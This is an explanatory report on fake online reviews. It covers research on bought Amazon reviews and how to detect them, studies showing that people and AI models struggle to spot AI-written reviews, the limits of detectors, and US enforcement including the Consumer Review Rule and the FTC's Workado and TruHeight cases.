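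Sellers often cut prices and bought more advertising during a campaign, which may explain some of the extra sales. To isolate the effect of the reviews, the researchers used a mass deletion in mid-March 2020, when Amazon removed a large number of reviews at once, without its usual delay. The sellers of 78 products had started recruiting reviewers around that time and gained almost no reviews from it. Products whose sellers had recruited at other times had a 31% better sales rank than those products. This is good evidence that bought reviews increase sales, but the size of the effect is less certain. Only 48 of the 78 products remained after the researchers matched similar products. The deletion also coincided with the start of the pandemic, which may have affected some kinds of product more than others.

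The study found that sales fell soon after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, and the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. Some of that rise is probably arithmetic, because bought five-star reviews were no longer diluting the bad ones. But average ratings also ended up lower than when the campaigns began, and products listed for less than 60 days did worst. Two months after their sellers stopped recruiting, more than 20% of their new reviews were one-star. These results are evidence against economists' argument that fake reviews could be fairly harmless. They reasoned that if good products gain most from early attention, their makers should be the keenest buyers, and a bought review would work like an advertisement.

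The wording of the complaints fits this too. The distinctive words in one-star reviews from before a campaign were specific to a product, such as "earplug" or "milk frother", while in later ones they were phrases such as "stop work" and "waste money". The difference was modest, since software told the two groups apart correctly 61% to 75% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

Customers' disappointment could in principle discourage sellers from buying reviews. Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026) covered a George Mason University study suggesting that businesses that use fake positive reviews can damage their reputation and lose consumers' trust. That is a serious threat to well-known brands, but He and co-authors found almost none among the buyers of reviews, and little-known sellers have less reputation to lose.

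### Why the reviews stayed up so long

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on the products in the sample, compared with 23% on competing products. It seems to have chosen them fairly well, since the deleted reviews had higher ratings, more photographs and longer text than those it left up, which are the features agents ask for. But deletion took more than 100 days on average, with a median of 53, and by then most campaigns were long over. The researchers did not see Amazon punish sellers by banning them, removing their products or pushing those products down in search results.

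Oak and Shafiq saw even less enforcement. Over six weeks, nearly half of the products they tracked lost no reviews, and Amazon removed only 20 of the 1,600. They probably missed many later deletions, though, because six weeks is shorter than the 53-day median.

The delay has two plausible explanations. Oak and Shafiq stress the cost of mistakes, since the reviewers are paying customers with mostly normal purchase histories, and Amazon loses business by banning them. The less flattering explanation is that Amazon collects a fee on the reviewer's order and on every sale the review brings in. He et al. could not tell whether Amazon was weighing these profits against its reputation or simply under-regulating.

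Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating Amazon's marketing practices around reviews, according to *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), an October report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project. One question, according to the Bureau's documents, is whether Amazon has a "business interest" in letting fake reviews stay up. The investigation is still open, and the Bureau has made no finding against the company.

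Osborne says the trade in reviews is still thriving, often on Facebook, and has spread to Google, where some Canadian professional practices have reportedly paid for reviews. She wants a new federal law requiring platforms that host reviews to impose harsher penalties, such as suspending sellers or ranking their products lower in search. The law would also require social media companies to block more search terms and vet their advertisers better. Better vetting would address a real weakness, because 75% of the reviewers in Oak and Shafiq's survey found the trade through targeted Facebook advertisements. Osborne also suggests that platforms try other review systems, and thinks awareness campaigns do little good.

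### Finding sellers through their reviewers

Sellers who buy reviews draw on the same fairly small pool of people, while a normal product's reviews come from a scattering of Amazon's millions of customers. This overlap is hard to hide by writing the reviews differently. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) uses it to look for the sellers' products instead of individual fake reviews.

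They treated the store as a network in which two products are linked if the same person has reviewed both. Products with bought reviews formed dense clumps. The two most useful measurements were the clustering coefficient, which shows how often a product's neighbors are linked to each other, and eigenvector centrality, which is high when a product shares reviewers with products that also share many reviewers with others.

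The researchers took the products from the Facebook groups and 2,714 competing products, trained a classifier on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. They repeated this with different kinds of information. For the review text, they used the 1,000 most distinctive words. "Metadata" includes the number of reviews, their timing and their star ratings.

| Information used | Products sorted correctly | Review-buying products caught | Other products wrongly flagged |
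|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer network | 82.1% | 79.7% | 16.1% |
| Metadata | 81.1% | 74.8% | 14.2% |
| Review text | 77.0% | 55.9% | 7.1% |
| Images | 59.9% | 34.3% | 20.8% |
| Everything | 86.0% | 83.2% | 11.9% |

The network model was only one percentage point more accurate than the metadata model, so the case for it rests mainly on how hard it is to evade. A seller can ask for different wording, spread the reviews over several weeks or accept a few four-star ratings, but none of this changes who posts the reviews. The network model doesn't use review text, so it would work equally well whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. To evade the model, a seller would need reviewers who hadn't worked for other sellers, and those are scarce. This argument is convincing but untested, since nobody in the data was trying to evade the model.

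Reviewers have noticed that Amazon's software can link an agent's customers to each other. One told Oak and Shafiq about ordering a vacuum cleaner through an agent, who then offered more products. When the reviewer went back to Amazon, it was already recommending one of those products because people with similar purchases had bought it.

An accuracy of 82% is too low for automatic bans. If 500 of 10,000 products had bought reviews, the network model would catch about 400 of them but also flag about 1,530 of the other 9,500, so roughly four in five flags would be false. Bans would also tempt sellers to buy fake reviews for their rivals to get them banned. He and colleagues therefore recommend ranking suspected products lower in search results, which would remove the profit from buying reviews and do less damage when the model is wrong.

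The method can also work without a list of known offenders. The researchers sorted about 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 groups by network features and metadata. Two groups contained only 3.4% of the products but about 70% of the products the classifier flagged as having bought reviews. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier was trained on the same kinds of features.

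More recent work suggests that outsiders could also do this monitoring, so regulators would not have to rely on a platform's own count of its fake reviews. *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (2026) presents a method that uses only public data and finds 92.2% of the reviewers whom researchers had independently seen being recruited. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 belonged to products that had appeared in the Facebook groups.

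Amazon has evidence that outsiders lack, such as search histories and payment details. Oak and Shafiq suggest looking for customers who refuse an obvious coupon, avoid spending a gift card balance, or always post their reviews 10 to 15 days after delivery. Reviewers could change these habits once they knew Amazon was checking for them. Oak and Shafiq also recommend decoys, such as investigators who pose as reviewers or agents. Amazon has already run one sting in which its investigators posed as sellers.

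### Lawsuits against review brokers

Amazon has mostly taken the brokers to court. In 2022, it announced legal actions against people who ran more than 11,000 websites and social media groups. In 2023, it took legal action against more than 150 "bad actors" in the US, China and Europe, according to Amazon (2024).

Amazon has since won some of these cases. In August 2025, its law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), announced that a court in Washington state had ordered more than 75 domains transferred to Amazon, its largest such seizure. In June 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported that Amazon had also won its first joint lawsuit with the Better Business Bureau, a nonprofit that rates businesses. The defendant had sold fake reviews for both organizations' sites, and the firm said the court ordered the domains disabled and handed over and awarded attorneys' fees. Amazon's *Second joint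 lawsuit with Better Business Bureau targets fake review brokers* describes a case the two organizations filed in July 2025 against a site that offered "Five Star Amazon Verified Reviews" and fake negative reviews of competitors.

These cases are slow compared with a six-day campaign. The joint lawsuit that ended in June 2026 began in 2024. Losing a domain is also a fairly small setback for a broker, who can register another. Similarly, He and co-authors found that new Facebook groups quickly replaced those that the company deleted. The cases mostly leave out the sellers, who pay for everything, and He and co-authors think Amazon should target them instead. US law now bans buying reviews, but most of the sellers that the researchers could trace were in China, where a US regulator would have trouble collecting a fine.

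### What purchase verification stops

Requiring a purchase sets a minimum cost for a fake review, because someone has to place and pay for a real order. Without that requirement, a fake review costs only as much as its text, which is now close to nothing. A thousand bought reviews of the cheaply made $25 product would cost its seller about $19,000, even if the text were free.

Verification also protects sellers from each other. A seller who wanted to plant a bad verified review on a rival's $25 product would have to buy it at full price, and the rival would keep the profit. He et al. saw sellers ask only for positive reviews, and suggest this as a reason.

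Trustpilot, a site for reviews of businesses, accepts both verified and unverified reviews. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, analyzed 13.8 million of its reviews from 2023 and 2024. In the week after OpenAI released a new model, unverified reviews became more negative relative to verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover suspect that businesses were using AI to attack competitors. The effect was small, and another possible explanation is that Trustpilot's filters are better at catching businesses that praise themselves. Trustpilot removes about 6% of reviews as fake, and its software finds about 82% of those.

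Verifying purchases does little to stop refunded reviews, because the customer does pay and the seller then returns the money through PayPal, where Amazon cannot see it. Among the reviews that He and co-authors tracked, 98% of those Amazon deleted came from verified purchases, compared with 96% of those it left up, so the label was almost no help in identifying fake reviews. Some brokers don't need to recruit customers. The defendants in the 75-domain case used fraudulent customer accounts to buy the products and post the reviews themselves. ABA Journal's *Amazon sues review-selling websites, alleging fake online reviews* reports another suit over bogus "verified purchase" reviews sold alongside bundles of "helpful" votes.

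*Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* estimates that about one in eight verified five-star reviews in a 2023 collection of Amazon reviews showed strong signs of coordinated recruitment. The figure for all five-star reviews was nearly one in five, so the rate among unverified ones must have been considerably higher. Verification seems to reduce the problem without coming close to solving it.

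Reviewers write the reviews themselves, and AI has made that easier. Agents told Oak and Shafiq that they always ask for at least 300 words, and one agent had offered a reviewer $5 extra for more than 200. Five reviewers said they ignored advice about length because they found it hard to write that much praise.

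## Can anyone tell an AI-written review from a real one?

Shoppers generally can't recognize AI-written reviews. Software can when its makers have trained it on text from the same AI model, but a platform rarely knows which model a faker used. This makes it harder for platforms to act against fake reviews, which chatbots have made easier to write. Some paid reviewers on Amazon found it hard to write hundreds of words of praise, and a chatbot now does it in seconds.

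### The Nottingham experiments

Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), mostly at the University of Nottingham, tested both people and chatbots in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*. They began with 1,000 home and kitchen reviews from a public collection of Amazon reviews. These averaged 30 words, and more than half contained a misspelling. The researchers used such findings to instruct OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 to vary the length, keep the tone casual, use slang and capitals sparingly, and make about five mistakes in every ten reviews. They also gave it the details of each product. The final test had 25 of these generated reviews and 25 real ones picked at random from the 1,000.

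The generated reviews averaged 66 words and 3.9 stars, while the real ones averaged 36 words and 4.4 stars. Meng and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two sets, but with 25 reviews in each, they could have reliably detected only a large one. Length and star rating may therefore have given the judges some clues.

The human judges were 288 UK adults, a sample matched to the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Each read all 50 reviews in random order, next to the product information, and decided whether a person or an AI had written each one. They were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. They recognized 65.8% of the real reviews but only 35.8% of the generated ones.

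The judges' average confidence was 67%, and the more confident ones were no more accurate. Neither spending longer on a review nor being familiar with AI improved accuracy. Younger people did slightly better. Accuracy rose slightly during the test but leveled off at around 51.5%. According to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*, Balázs Kovács, a professor at Yale, has also found that people can't tell AI-generated reviews from human ones.

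Meng and colleagues then gave the same 50 reviews to seven leading AI models, three times each.

| Judge | Real reviews judged real | AI reviews caught |
|---|---|---|
| People | 65.8% | 35.8% |
| ChatGPT-o1 | 100% | 1.3% |
| Grok-3 | 100% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 89.3% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 86.7% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 84.0% | 9.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80.0% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7% | 30.7% |

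The models' reported accuracy ranged from 35.6% to 50%, so none of them beat guessing. The lowest figure is Gemma's, and it doesn't match the Gemma row above, which averages 43%, though both are below 50%. ChatGPT-o1 judged reviews it had written itself and recognized one in 75 attempts. Grok-3 called every review real and scored 50% only because half of them were.

### Why people distrust praise and models trust length

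People seem to have judged largely by the star rating. The higher a real review's rating, the fewer people recognized it as real (a correlation of −0.72). The higher a generated review's rating, the more people recognized it as generated (0.75). Suspicion of praise, which Meng and colleagues call a "scepticism bias", explains both results. People were not suspicious of reviews in general, since they judged 65% of them to be real.

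Most of the models made the opposite mistake and labeled nearly every review real. Meng and colleagues call this a "veracity bias" and suggest that it comes from training on mostly human text, which makes "real" the safe guess. The models were also more likely to label long reviews real, so they recognized long real reviews better than short ones but mistook long generated reviews for real more often.

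Both habits are easy to exploit. A faker who wants to fool human readers can take off a star and add a small complaint, and one who wants to fool a chatbot can write a longer review. Fake bad reviews of a competitor are especially likely to go unnoticed, because people seldom doubt a bad review.

The study used only 50 reviews from one product category, one generator and one standard instruction to the judges. All seven models date from early 2025 or before. Newer ones may judge better, but they presumably also write better fakes. The instructions for writing the fakes took some research to develop, but the paper includes them, so a faker can now copy them.

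### Why trained classifiers score so much higher

Other researchers have reported high accuracy by training a classifier instead of asking a chatbot. A classifier is a program that learns which patterns of wording distinguish human from AI writing by studying thousands of labeled examples. Anshuman and Balaji (2025), in *An Optimized Machine Learning Classifier for Detecting Fake Reviews Using Extracted Features*, reached 95.4% accuracy on a public set of 40,432 reviews. The set appears to be one that other researchers built with GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019.

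A classifier scored even higher on a more demanding dataset in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, by Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach. They generated about 78,000 reviews with six newer models, using 50 prompts and 117 tones of voice. They told the models to sound human and sometimes had them rewrite their own drafts with added mistakes. The human examples came from Google reviews posted before 2018, when hardly anyone could have used AI to write them. The classifier's F1-score, which combines the share of AI reviews it caught with the share of its flags that were right, was 99.98%.

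These results are compatible with the Nottingham ones. *Can You Really Trust That Review?* (Agrahari, Kumar and Singh, 2025) treats each AI model as an author with its own style because each has habits of vocabulary and sentence structure. A classifier trained on thousands of reviews by the same six authors, writing from the same prompts, can learn those habits even if no human reader notices them. The Nottingham judges had no examples to learn from. A platform can train a classifier on the models it knows about, but the next fake review may come from a different model with a different prompt.

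Classifiers do worse on text unlike their training data. When Schäfer and colleagues tested their classifier on a benchmark of Reddit posts, news and film reviews, its performance dropped. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) tested classifiers on text from models released after the classifiers' training data was collected. The share of AI text they missed varied widely from one model to the next, which is evidence that they had learned the quirks of their datasets rather than general signs of AI writing.

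The clearest measurements come from academic peer reviews, the reports that scholars write on each other's papers. The detector in *Sem-Detect* (2026) caught 91% of AI-written reports when tested on the models and prompts it had trained on. It caught 67% when the models were unfamiliar, and 65% when the prompts were unfamiliar too. Even then, at least 96% of the reports it flagged were AI-written, so its main error was missing fakes. Other classifiers make worse errors. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), some missed the reports from an unfamiliar model, while others wrongly flagged many reports that people had written with some AI help.

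Shopping reviews are probably harder for a detector to classify because they contain less text. Schäfer and colleagues trained their classifier on reviews of 100 to 300 words, at least three times the average length in the Nottingham sample. Kovács found that short texts may fool detectors. Watermarking, in which the AI company hides a statistical pattern in everything its model writes, doesn't currently work on text as short as a review, according to Meng and colleagues.

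Retraining a detector helps, but it can only happen after a new model is released. *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) argues that new models appear too quickly to collect sample reviews from all of them. It proposes a detection method meant to work on unfamiliar models, and tests it on reviews written by Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. This is the right kind of test, but a platform would have to repeat it for each new model. In 2024, OpenAI alone released at least four models that could write reviews.

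### Workado's 98% detector

In 2025, the FTC brought a case over the gap between an AI detector's test score and its accuracy in ordinary use. Workado, an Arizona company, sold its "AI Content Detector" to marketers, students and other writers for $49 a month. It advertised that the detector was 98.3% accurate at telling whether AI had written a text, and that the detector was trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries.

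The FTC alleged in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025) that Workado had neither built nor trained the model behind its AI detector, and had not tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had developed the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for free. They had trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% accuracy figure came from tests on academic writing. On other writing, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-generated text.

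When the FTC announced the case, it gave the accuracy on general text as 53% and quoted an official who called the product "no better than a coin toss". That comparison is a little unfair, because 53.2% is the share of AI text the detector caught, not its overall accuracy. If half of the test texts were AI-generated and both figures come from the same test, the detector must have recognized about 96% of the human texts, while a coin toss would have wrongly flagged half of them. The detector was poor mainly because it missed nearly half of the AI text, and missing AI text is also the typical failure in the 2026 tests.

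The FTC's order against Workado became final in August 2025. According to the FTC's summary, Workado may not advertise a detector's accuracy without reliable evidence, must post a description of that evidence within a day of making any such claim, and must tell eligible customers about the settlement. The order includes no fine.

Detectors can also help people disguise fake reviews, since anyone with access to one can run a review through it and keep editing until it passes. Workado's product highlighted the sentences that sounded robotic and suggested rewrites, and one advertisement promised to turn AI text into "undetectable AI content".

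### What a 5% error rate does to honest reviewers

Even a detector that performs as claimed can wrongly flag many honest reviewers. Suppose a site receives 10,000 reviews, 10% of them fake, and its detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones. Suppose also, for now, that AI wrote all of the fakes and none of the real reviews. The detector flags 900 of the 1,000 fakes and 450 of the 9,000 real reviews, so one flag in three is wrong.

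The 10% figure is plausible. Meng and colleagues cite a 2023 UK government study that found at least one in ten product reviews on e-commerce platforms was probably fake. If fakes are rarer, the same detector does much worse.

| Share of reviews that are fake | Fakes caught | Real reviews flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 33% |
| 3% | 270 | 485 | 64% |
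| 1% | 90 | 495 | 85% |

Overall accuracy doesn't show this problem. In the 10% case, the detector sorts 9,450 of the 10,000 reviews correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise 94.5% accuracy. But Grok-3's policy of calling every review real, which looked no better than guessing in Nottingham, would score 90% here without catching a single fake.

If 10% of reviews are fake and the detector catches 90% of them, it could wrongly flag only about 0.5% of real reviews for no more than one flag in twenty to be wrong. Setting it to flag only the most blatant cases would reduce wrong flags, but it would also catch fewer fakes. A text detector is therefore a poor basis for deleting reviews automatically. It may still help decide which reviews to check against other evidence, such as whether the reviewer belongs to a network that reviews the same sellers' products.

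### How many reviews are AI-written

The most specific estimate comes from Pangram, a company that sells an AI detector. *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* (Spero, 2025) reports that Pangram found shares of 5.2% for baby products, 5% for beauty, 4.4% for wellness and 1.7% for gardening. The sample covered best-selling products, so it may not represent Amazon as a whole.

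If Pangram's detector wrongly flagged 1% of human reviews, about a third of the 3% it flagged would be human-written. If it also caught only two-thirds of the AI reviews, as the *Sem-Detect* detector did with unfamiliar models, the two errors would cancel out and the true share would still be about 3%. Without error rates for Amazon reviews specifically, the safest estimate is "a few percent in mid-2025".

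The share has probably risen since. According to Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026), more than a third of the webpages published since ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI authorship in July 2026, and that share was growing. But webpages include marketing copy and articles written to attract search traffic, so the share among reviews could easily be much lower.

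Without using detectors, Lerman and colleagues found that unverified Trustpilot reviews became more negative after OpenAI released a model or cut its prices. They compared the weeks before and after ten such dates in 2023 and 2024. Relative to verified reviews, the share of one-star ratings among unverified reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points, and the share of five-star ratings fell by 0.46 points.

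The pattern was clearest after new models came out, while price cuts alone had little effect. It peaked three to five days after the date and was strongest for companies with very few or very many reviews. Lerman and colleagues suggest that a few bad reviews can badly hurt a small company, while a large one has many customers to lose. They had expected AI to make reviews more alike, but found no significant change in the reviews' similarity or length. If AI did write the extra one-star reviews, analyzing the text in bulk would not have revealed it.

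This approach can't estimate the overall share of AI-written reviews because it measures only the short-term change after each date, and only in reviews that Trustpilot's filters let through. Lerman and colleagues therefore treat their result as a lower bound. That is reasonable if AI caused the change, but the data don't show who wrote the reviews. For AI to cause a change within days, fake reviewers would also have to switch to new models very quickly.

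### AI-written does not mean fake

The study that Meng and colleagues cite for the 10% figure defined a fake review as one that doesn't reflect a genuine experience and is designed to mislead, regardless of who or what wrote it. If a customer who likes a blender asks a chatbot to turn three notes into a paragraph, the resulting review is AI-written but not fake. The people in Oak and Shafiq's study were paid to write fake reviews in their own words, and a perfect AI detector would have missed practically all of the 2020 trade in fake Amazon reviews.

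In the earlier example, AI wrote every fake review and no real ones. Suppose instead that AI wrote half of the 1,000 fakes, and that 3% of the 9,000 honest customers also used it to write their reviews.

| | Written with AI | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Honest review | 270 | 8,730 |
| Fake review | 500 | 500 |

A detector that never made a mistake about authorship would flag 770 reviews, 270 of them (35%) from honest customers, and would miss 500 fakes. The share of wrong flags would be about the same as with the flawed detector in the first example, but it would miss five times as many fakes. The proportions are invented, but improving the detector can't solve the problem, because it detects whether AI wrote a review, not whether the review is fake.

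Pangram's data can't separate the two groups either. TechRadar's *Fake AI reviews are going to be a massive problem very soon* reports that 93% of the suspected AI reviews came from verified purchases. That could mean most came from honest customers, but nearly all the bought reviews that He and colleagues tracked were verified too. Of the suspected AI reviews, 74% gave five stars, compared with 56% of the others. Paid praise would produce that pattern, but so would satisfied customers who use AI because they don't enjoy writing.

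US federal law targets reviews that misrepresent the reviewer or the experience. An honest customer who uses a chatbot to write a review does neither, so Spero's claim that leaving AI-generated reviews is illegal is too broad.

Honest reviewers who use AI would also lose credibility if they were mistaken for fakers. Knight, Bart and Yang (2025) studied restaurant reviews on Yelp and product reviews on Amazon, and found that readers thought less of reviews in which a detector found signs of AI. The same was true when the researchers compared reviews by the same person before and after a change in AI use. In the study's experiments, readers thought less of a review when told that AI had written it, even if a person had.

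## The US rule against fake reviews and the TruHeight case

Fake reviews and testimonials were already illegal under Section 5 when the Consumer Review Rule took effect on October 21, 2024, so the rule banned little that was new. Its main effect was to let the FTC recover money faster and to let courts add fines.

### What the AMG Capital ruling took away

The FTC used to recover money from deceptive companies by suing them in federal court under section 13(b) of the FTC Act. In the LeadClick case, the trial court ordered the company to give up the $11.9 million it had taken. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a case about payday loans, that section 13(b) does not authorize orders to pay money.

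That left a much slower route, which the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) describes in explaining why the agency wanted a rule. The FTC first has to bring an administrative case and win an order telling the company to stop, which may not become final until the company has exhausted its appeals. The FTC then has to file a separate federal lawsuit and prove that the conduct was fraudulent or dishonest before it can recover money for consumers. If the company has broken a specific FTC rule, a single federal lawsuit is enough. The FTC can also ask that court for civil penalties, which it can't do for a first breach of Section 5 alone.

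The FTC took almost two years to write the rule, from a first notice in November 2022 to the final text in August 2024. Only four of the 100 relevant comments on its proposal called a rule unnecessary. A car dealers' association argued that the difficulty of getting money from offenders did not justify a rule. An individual objected that the rule would not remove fake reviews because they are too hard to trace. The FTC answered that it should not go without a rule just because some violators are hard to catch, and that existing law was not deterring enough people.

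The individual had a point. The rule raises the amount a violator loses if caught but not the chance of being caught, which is close to zero for a seller abroad or an affiliate with a throwaway account.

### The six prohibitions

The FTC groups the rule into six prohibitions. The first takes up two rows of this table because the rule treats people who make fake endorsements more strictly than people who buy or spread them.

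| What the rule bans | Which messages | Must the business have known? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, creating or selling fake endorsements | Consumer reviews and testimonials | No |
| Buying fake reviews, getting them from insiders, or spreading fake testimonials | Consumer reviews and testimonials | Knew or should have known |
| Paying for reviews that express a set opinion | Consumer reviews only | No |
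| Insiders' endorsements that hide the connection | Consumer reviews and testimonials | Depends on the insider's role |
| Passing off a company-controlled site or body as an independent reviewer | Opinions other than consumer reviews | No |
| Suppressing bad reviews by threats, or hiding them and presenting the rest as complete | Consumer reviews only | Only for false accusations |
| Buying or selling fake followers, views and similar signs of influence | Social media metrics | Knew or should have known |

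The ban on paying for reviews that express a particular opinion is the one that fits the Amazon trade of 2020, in which sellers refunded customers for five-star reviews. An offer can be illegal even if it only implies this condition. The FTC's example is a steakhouse that offers customers a $5 coupon for saying how much they loved their visit. Businesses may offer a discount to anyone who writes a review, because disappointed customers can get it too. Some commenters wanted the rule to allow payment for praise if the review disclosed it. The FTC refused, partly because many shoppers see only the average star rating, where no disclosure can appear, and partly because some people will invent a good experience to get the money.

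Under the rule, sellers are liable, and so are agents who sell reviews. According to FTC staff, a shopper who accepts money for a five-star review does not break the ban on buying opinions. Only someone in the business of producing fake reviews can be liable for writing them. Websites that just host consumer reviews are exempt from the ban on fakes, even if they ask customers for reviews and calculate average ratings, and the rule gives them no duty to investigate. When several commenters asked the FTC to make platforms responsible, it replied that this was outside the rule's scope but that platforms bear significant responsibility for fighting fake reviews.

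Under the rule's insider provisions, officers and managers must disclose their position whenever they review their own company's products, but a review by an ordinary employee is covered only if an officer or manager asked for it. One consumer told the FTC that they bought a service because of a glowing review, then learned that the reviewer was a salesperson who earned a commission on the purchase. If no officer or manager had requested that review, the insider provisions would not cover it, though Section 5 could.

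The ban on company-controlled reviewers goes back to cases such as one from 2017 against trampoline sellers who ran trampoline review sites and presented them as independent. The FTC cites their conduct in its warning letters as the kind that could now bring civil penalties.

The FTC had proposed a seventh prohibition, on moving reviews of one product to the page of a different one. It dropped the proposal after businesses disputed how different the second product would have to be for the ban to apply.

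### What a business has to know

A company that buys reviews or spreads testimonials is liable under the rule if it "knew or should have known" that they were fake. Retailers and trade associations wanted the rule to require actual knowledge, while a consumer group wanted no knowledge requirement. The FTC kept the "knew or should have known" standard and gave examples of warning signs. Reviews may arrive too soon after purchase to reflect use of the product, arrive in large numbers at once, or describe the wrong product. A person who records a testimonial and then asks for a sample has probably not used the product. The FTC also cited its case against Google, in which it alleged that the company had radio presenters read a scripted testimonial for a phone and refused to give them the phone.

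A business that ignores such signs may be liable. But the FTC says it does not intend companies to be liable merely because they have no program for monitoring their endorsers. This standard is less strict than the one in the Legacy Learning settlement, and it seems to give merchants little reason to look at their affiliates' clips.

To obtain civil penalties, the FTC must also show that the defendant actually knew, or that the circumstances fairly imply it knew, that its conduct was deceptive and that the rule prohibited it. Refunds for consumers do not require this proof, so a small company could have to repay its customers for fake reviews but avoid a fine because it had plausibly never heard of the rule.

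The maximum penalty was $51,744 per violation when the FTC published the rule and had risen to $53,088 by December 2025. The FTC was still using that figure in April 2026 for breaches of an FTC order, which carry the same maximum. When one business asked whether this meant about $50,000 per fake review, the FTC replied that courts will decide how to count violations, must weigh factors set by statute, and may impose much less. If a court counted each review or clip separately, a company with 1,000 fake reviews could face up to about $53 million, and an affiliate with 75 AI clips could face up to about $4 million, which hardly any affiliate could pay.

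### How the rule applies to affiliates

The rule applies to businesses, which it defines as people or companies that sell products or services. The FTC says this includes an endorser who is in the business of selling testimonials, and its staff say that influencers who post endorsements for a living can be liable if they lie about having used a product. An affiliate probably counts as a business because it promotes a merchant's product for money, but the staff's examples involve influencers hired by a company, not people paid by commission.

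The FTC says explicitly that the rule covers AI-generated reviews. The rule is less straightforward for AI-generated people. The proposed text banned testimonials by anyone who "does not exist". Trade associations complained that this would cover satire, and the FTC realized that it would also cover virtual influencers, the computer-generated characters that some brands use on social media. The final text instead bans material misrepresentations that the endorser exists, so whether a clip with an AI-generated person breaks the rule depends on what it leads viewers to believe.

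FTC staff apply the rule to the stock avatars that TikTok offers advertisers. The rule does not forbid the avatars, but using one to give a fake testimonial would break it. If an AI presenter says she has drunk a smoothie every morning for a year, the clip misrepresents her experience. It also misrepresents her as a real person unless viewers can tell that she is artificial. Labeling her as AI would presumably fix the second problem, but the clip would still misrepresent her experience unless the whole thing were obviously fiction.

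Some common affiliate practices fall outside the rule. An affiliate can praise a product they have used and dislike without breaking the rule, because FTC staff say it covers false accounts of what happened but not false opinions. A merchant can also pay affiliates on condition that they praise its product without breaking the ban on buying opinions. That ban applies to consumer reviews, and the FTC treats a hired influencer's post or a sponsored blogger's "review" as a testimonial.

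The rule requires disclosure only from insiders, meaning officers, managers, employees and agents. FTC staff say "agents" means people such as advertising and public relations representatives, not influencers. An affiliate who hides a commission breaches Section 5, as the Endorsement Guides interpret it, but not the rule, so a first offense carries no civil penalty.

| What the affiliate posts | Consumer Review Rule | Section 5 |
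|---|---|---|
| AI presenter, passed off as real, says she has used the blender for a year | Breach | Breach |
| Real person describes using a blender they have never touched | Breach | Breach |
| Real user praises a blender they dislike | No breach | Breach |
| Real user gives an honest opinion and hides the commission | No breach | Breach |
| AI presenter lists the blender's real features | No breach | Usually no breach |

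The rule would have covered the fake news sites that promoted LeanSpa's diet products, since the reporter and the satisfied readers were invented. Its ban on fake independent review sites probably would not have applied, because it covers sites whose owner sells one of the products under review, and an affiliate usually sells none of them. So an affiliate can call its page independent while earning commissions without violating that ban, and the FTC would have to rely on Section 5 to challenge the claim.

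Merchants can be liable for testimonials that they "cause" others to spread, and paying a commission on them looks like a clear way of doing so. The rule exempts general invitations to purchasers to post about their experiences. The FTC's explanation uses the looser wording "the general public or past customers", which a merchant with an open affiliate program might cite in its defense. But the exemption in the rule itself is limited to "purchasers", and many affiliates never buy the product. Affiliate networks are harder to hold liable because the provision on spreading testimonials covers only those about a company's own business or the products it sells, and a network doesn't sell the merchant's products. The FTC would have to show that the network itself wrote, created or sold the fake endorsement, or rely on Section 5 and the *LeadClick* test instead.

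### TruHeight

The most detailed case under the rule so far concerns Vanilla Chip, a Las Vegas company that trades as TruHeight. Since 2020 it has sold gummies, capsules and protein shakes that supposedly make children and teenagers taller, mostly at $25 to $45 each. In April 2026, the FTC charged the company and its two founders, Eden Stelmach and Justin Rapoport, with deceptive advertising, and they agreed to settle at the same time.

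The complaint, *In the Matter of Vanilla Chip LLC*, first challenges the product claims. TruHeight advertised that clinical studies showed its products worked. According to the FTC, the company relied mainly on one study that it had sponsored, which followed 32 participants for six months and did not control for sleep or diet. These products are unusually well suited to testimonials because children grow anyway, and a parent whose 12-year-old gains several inches in a year cannot easily tell whether the gummies contributed.

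In 2021 and 2022, TruHeight offered Amazon customers a free product if they left a five-star review and sent the company a screenshot. Oak and Shafiq studied customers who received similar offers. In April 2023, Rapoport personally offered to reimburse two people for products after they had posted five-star reviews on Amazon. From December 2023, TruHeight offered customers 10% off their next order for posting a five-star review with a photograph on its own website.

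TruHeight's employees also posed as customers and reviewed products they had not used. In one review, a mother said she had measured her 13-year-old daughter and found her an inch taller. The company's website had several thousand five-star reviews. The FTC said in its announcement that employees wrote them, but in its complaint it said only that they wrote "numerous" reviews among those thousands. The complaint is more carefully worded, so the true number may be well below the total. TruHeight told the FTC in December 2024 that it had taken down all the reviews on its site after receiving the agency's formal demand for information.

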